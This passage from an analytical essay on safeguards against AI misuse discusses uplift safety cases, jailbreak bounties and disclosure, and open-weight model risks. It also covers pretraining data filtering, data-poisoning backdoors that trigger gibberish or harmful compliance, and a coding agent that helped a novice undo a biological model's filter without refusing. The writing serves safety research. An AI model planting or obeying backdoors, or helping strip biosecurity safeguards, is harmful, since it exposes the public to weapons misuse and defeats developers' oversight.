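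Suitable experts are also scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents several models of AI-assisted cybercrime, but human experts estimated AI's effect in only one, ransomware against small businesses. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate the expert panels. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that high confidence in a safety case's main claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. If there are ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

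Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They propose choosing cautious values, but concede that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, also found confidence hard to quantify, but thought that trying to do so could improve the safety case. Trying to quantify seems useful in the uplift model too. The dollar figures in the example deserve little trust, but the finding that a lasting jailbreak defeats the safeguards would hold even if those figures changed greatly.

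Measurements could replace some of the experts' guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure how much more harm people can do with an advanced model than with conventional tools. In the uplift model, this difference is the gap between the success curves with and without the assistant.

Red-teamers are an imperfect substitute for attackers, so Clymer and colleagues try to make them stronger than the people they represent. The developer they describe hires skilled contractors, pays bonuses for successful attacks, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and excludes anyone with shares in the company. This works for lone novices, but the argument doesn't cover organised groups. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training members in jailbreaking.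 Members of a group can share a jailbreak and divide the work, but the uplift model treats each attempt as independent. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but say a developer can make all of them cautious. For a group like this, the developer would probably have to build a separate uplift model.

A red team also can't measure how long an attack takes if it never finds the attack. Simulating a sudden universal jailbreak is the best answer to this, because the simulation assumes that the safeguards fail completely. But the developer can't respond until it notices the jailbreak, so if criminals share one privately for two months, the one-month response starts two months late. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit harms that an attacker could cause within days or with only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open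 problem.

The developer also sets the threshold itself. Murray and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the American regulator requires that failures preventing a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. They note that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the risk it creates. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could translate its own risk levels into numbers but don't propose a value for $T$. A company could follow their method carefully and still pick a threshold that the people exposed to the risk would reject.

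In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineers at the University of York, object that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a finished system at release, while other industries develop them from the start of design until the system goes out of use. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Clymer and colleagues meet part of this objection, since the developer in their safety case keeps testing after release and treats the case as unfinished. But the case starts from a model that already has the dangerous capability, so it doesn't examine earlier decisions, such as the choice of training data.

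### Bounties and disclosure

A developer can pay outsiders to report attacks that its own testers miss. Clymer and colleagues include a jailbreak bounty among their safeguards, and propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A public bounty can also serve as the continuous red-teaming that their second policy requires.

In a joint post, Kirk and a colleague at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained how to run such programmes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define clearly what counts as a success, fix known weaknesses before opening a programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't automatically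 make a model safer. Professional Security reported that their advice drew partly on AISI's experience of judging the Gray Swan contest.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found the existing channels for reporting jailbreaks badly lacking. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete one. The two companies' programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks required researchers to sign confidentiality agreements, and the companies graded the reports themselves against unpublished criteria. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit without a confidentiality agreement, and researchers can publish after agreeing the timing with the company.

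Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest. Still, the confidentiality rules make a safety case hard to check, because an outsider can't tell whether a developer's risk estimate takes account of the jailbreaks reported to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, alert every affected company and eventually publish how long each company took to fix its weaknesses.

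### Who decides

AISI advises developers but can't block a release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of building knowledge to inform regulation. Its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models, and it keeps much of its work private, as The New York Times reported. Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", but under the five steps the company still makes the final judgement on its own safeguards.

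A government with more leverage can intervene. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in 2026, after an alleged jailbreak for a narrow range of cyber tasks. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the officials as improvising. A published safety case might have given the government and the developer a stated limit and estimates to argue over.

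In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind said it aimed to build safety cases showing that misuse risk is tolerably low. Murray and colleagues report that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic have begun to work safety cases into their research and governance. These are steps towards the general method, but they don't show that either company has used AISI's five steps or an uplift model to decide on a release.

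Companies' reporting also remains hard to compare. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. But these frameworks differ substantially in how they define and test their thresholds, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The paper also cites a review in which no model report met a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It also recommends that companies report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.

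## Protecting models when attackers can reach the weights or the training data

Open-weight models are hard to protect because users can leave out the classifiers and remove the refusals by fine-tuning. If the developer later discovers a flaw, it can't patch or recall the copies people have already downloaded. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. Refusals barely slowed AISI's testers when they tried recent open-weight models on hacking tasks.

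*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported that the sharing site Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models that people had fine-tuned specifically to remove their safeguards. Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by training finished models to forget dangerous knowledge, but fine-tuning consistently restores it within several hundred steps (updates to the model's parameters). The training seems to suppress the knowledge only superficially, without removing it.

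### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a team led by Kyle O'Brien of the non-profit research group EleutherAI and Stephen Casper, then at AISI, tried to stop a model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. Davies, the sixth of ten authors, gave technical, logistical and writing support.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms associated with biological threats, using a list that a language model compiled from scientific papers. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further review and go straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled examples, then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as dangerous. This second stage keeps ordinary biology texts from being discarded just because they mention pathogens. It took less than 1% of the computing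 power used to train the model.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on unfiltered text. For another, the team filtered the documents with the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of them in the main phase of training. For a third, the team again used only the word list in the main phase, but added the classifier in the final phase, when developers train a model on more specialised material. Adding the classifier reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%.

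For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest defences developers can add after training, scrambles a model's internal activity when it handles dangerous material. The researchers also tested a version that trains the model against simulated tampering with that activity.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless topics that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and built a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. Circuit breaking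 suppressed knowledge slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version. Neither filter noticeably harmed general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension.

Filtering's larger advantage appeared when the researchers tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted this far longer than the others, and AISI put the improvement over defences added after training at more than tenfold. Even fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

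A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, filtered models did well on their biology questions, while models with circuit breaking did not. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. An attacker who already has the right documents may need the model less, though a capable model could still explain them. For hosted models, the weakness might be useful, because a developer could connect a filtered model to a restricted library only for trusted scientists.

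Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on attitudes. In other experiments, models trained on text filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to turn toxic or compliant. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise knowledge to answer a virology question but not to be rude. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their model's score on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, while its useful abilities survived. The reduction was substantial, but the model still did better than chance on the test.

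### Why the protein filter was cheap to undo

Developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). The underlying study supports that claim less than *Deep Ignorance* did. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models learn from the amino-acid sequences of proteins much as chatbots learn from text. The team included several AISI researchers but not Davies.

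The filter worked as its designers intended. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations and were scored by the correlation between their predictions and laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. On all other proteins, the two gains were practically the same, at 0.232 and 0.231. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from one family of viruses, for which the unfiltered models' predictions were especially accurate.

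Fine-tuning on the withheld data then restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing.

The two studies involve similar amounts of computing, although they seem to disagree about whether filtering lasts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a full fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million operations, or 13 quintillion. The largest protein model needed at least as much computing to recover, at 14 to 24 quintillion operations. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost less than $100, provided the attacker had suitable data. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly what it takes to restore the knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues present it as the amount of fine-tuning their models resisted.

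The disagreement is therefore partly about what to compare filtering with. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with earlier defences, which it beat easily, while Maiwald and colleagues compared it with an attacker's budget. O'Brien's team concedes that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

The cost of restoring a filtered model depends more on the data than on the computing. Protein sequences are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably left out the cost of collecting them. Text that teaches someone to do serious harm is harder to assemble. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to build a good collection, but they don't know how good it would have to be. If a mediocre collection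 is enough, filtered language models may be almost as cheap to restore as the protein models.

Filtering therefore looks most durable where the missing information is scarce, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to sensitive data or to the models. Larger models may be a little better protected, because the cost of recovery rose with model size. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but a hundredfold increase would still leave it under $8,000. Lack of skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person with no expertise in biology who undid the filtering of another biological model in a single weekend, using a coding agent that never refused.

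None of these results measure how much harm anyone could do, because *Deep Ignorance* relied on quiz questions and the protein study on prediction tasks. The protein researchers also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and for fewer steps than the model family's original developers did. Longer training would probably have made the filter's effect larger.

### Poisoned training data

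An attacker may be able to influence a model's training without access to its weights. In his February 2025 talk, Davies said that data poisoning and misuse of fine-tuning services might be much harder to deal with than ordinary jailbreaks. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that a developer cannot rule out misuse of a fine-tuning service by checking each training example or answer separately.

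An attacker who poisons training data often wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can miss it because the model behaves normally the rest of the time. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so on this assumption an attacker would need more poisoned text as models grow, and poisoning should become less practical.

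*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. It was a joint project of AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Davies was one of four core contributors. He and Ed Chapman ran the early experiments that led to the main hypothesis, and he and Robert Kirk led the project.

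The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. Successful poisoning made a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The standard amount of training text is about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the following comparison with the old 0.1% assumption:

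| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Actual share of 250 documents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

The same 250 poisoned documents worked on both the smallest and the largest model. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned documents, the largest would have needed about 22 times as many as the smallest. The team also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the standard amount of text, which made little difference. Across all the models, the training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned documents in their training data.

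The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. A hundredfold increase in clean examples barely changed the attack's success. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger dataset gives attackers more places to plant the same number of documents.

The backdoors planted during the main phase of training were much milder. They made models produce gibberish or, in one case, switch from English to German. Anthropic described them as simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. In October 2025 Souly and colleagues did not know whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in certain situations, would require more documents. The number needed stayed constant up to their largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, but it may not stay constant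 in the leading commercial models, which were far larger.

The study shows that an attacker can plant a simple backdoor with very few documents, but it did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. Earlier studies of that question were inconclusive. In one of the study's experiments, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

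A small fixed number of poisoned documents is nevertheless hard to defend against. A filter meant to keep a model ignorant of a subject can probably miss a few documents without much harm, but a filter against poisoning has less room for error. If someone plants 25,000 poisoned documents, a filter that catches 99% of them still lets through 250. Defenders do have the advantage of moving second, so they can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to a plan.

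### The adaptation buffer

Davies's case for protecting hosted models depends on how far open-weight models lag behind them. He aimed to "preserve a gap between defensive and malicious use." The gap gives defenders an adaptation buffer, the time between when they learn of a dangerous capability and when attackers can get it cheaply. During that time, defenders might use the same models that attackers will later have to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

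AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best hosted models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Going by the middle of each range, defenders might have about five and a half months before open-weight models catch up, down from eight.

The estimate is based on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and two types of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer of those tests. AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The lag could be quite different in biology, which AISI did not test here.

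Open models' lag behind hosted ones may not keep shrinking. Two hosted models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the open models in its comparison had not matched them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, was also significantly below the newest leading models. But Kimi K3 came out only three months after the April models, too soon to show whether the lag had grown.

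Once an open model catches up with closed ones, price won't deter attackers for long. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

The shorter lag weakens Davies's argument but doesn't defeat it. Good safeguards on a hosted model now provide perhaps five or six months of protection instead of eight, and only if they hold. An attacker with a lasting jailbreak doesn't have to wait for an open model, and AISI's experts have repeatedly found universal jailbreaks within hours. Repairs also have to be faster to be as useful, since the one-month response that Clymer and colleagues allowed in their safety case would use up a quarter of a four-month buffer. Davies's other proposal, giving defenders new capabilities before everyone else, becomes more valuable as the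 lag shrinks, because each month of early access gives defenders an extra month that open-weight developers cannot take away.
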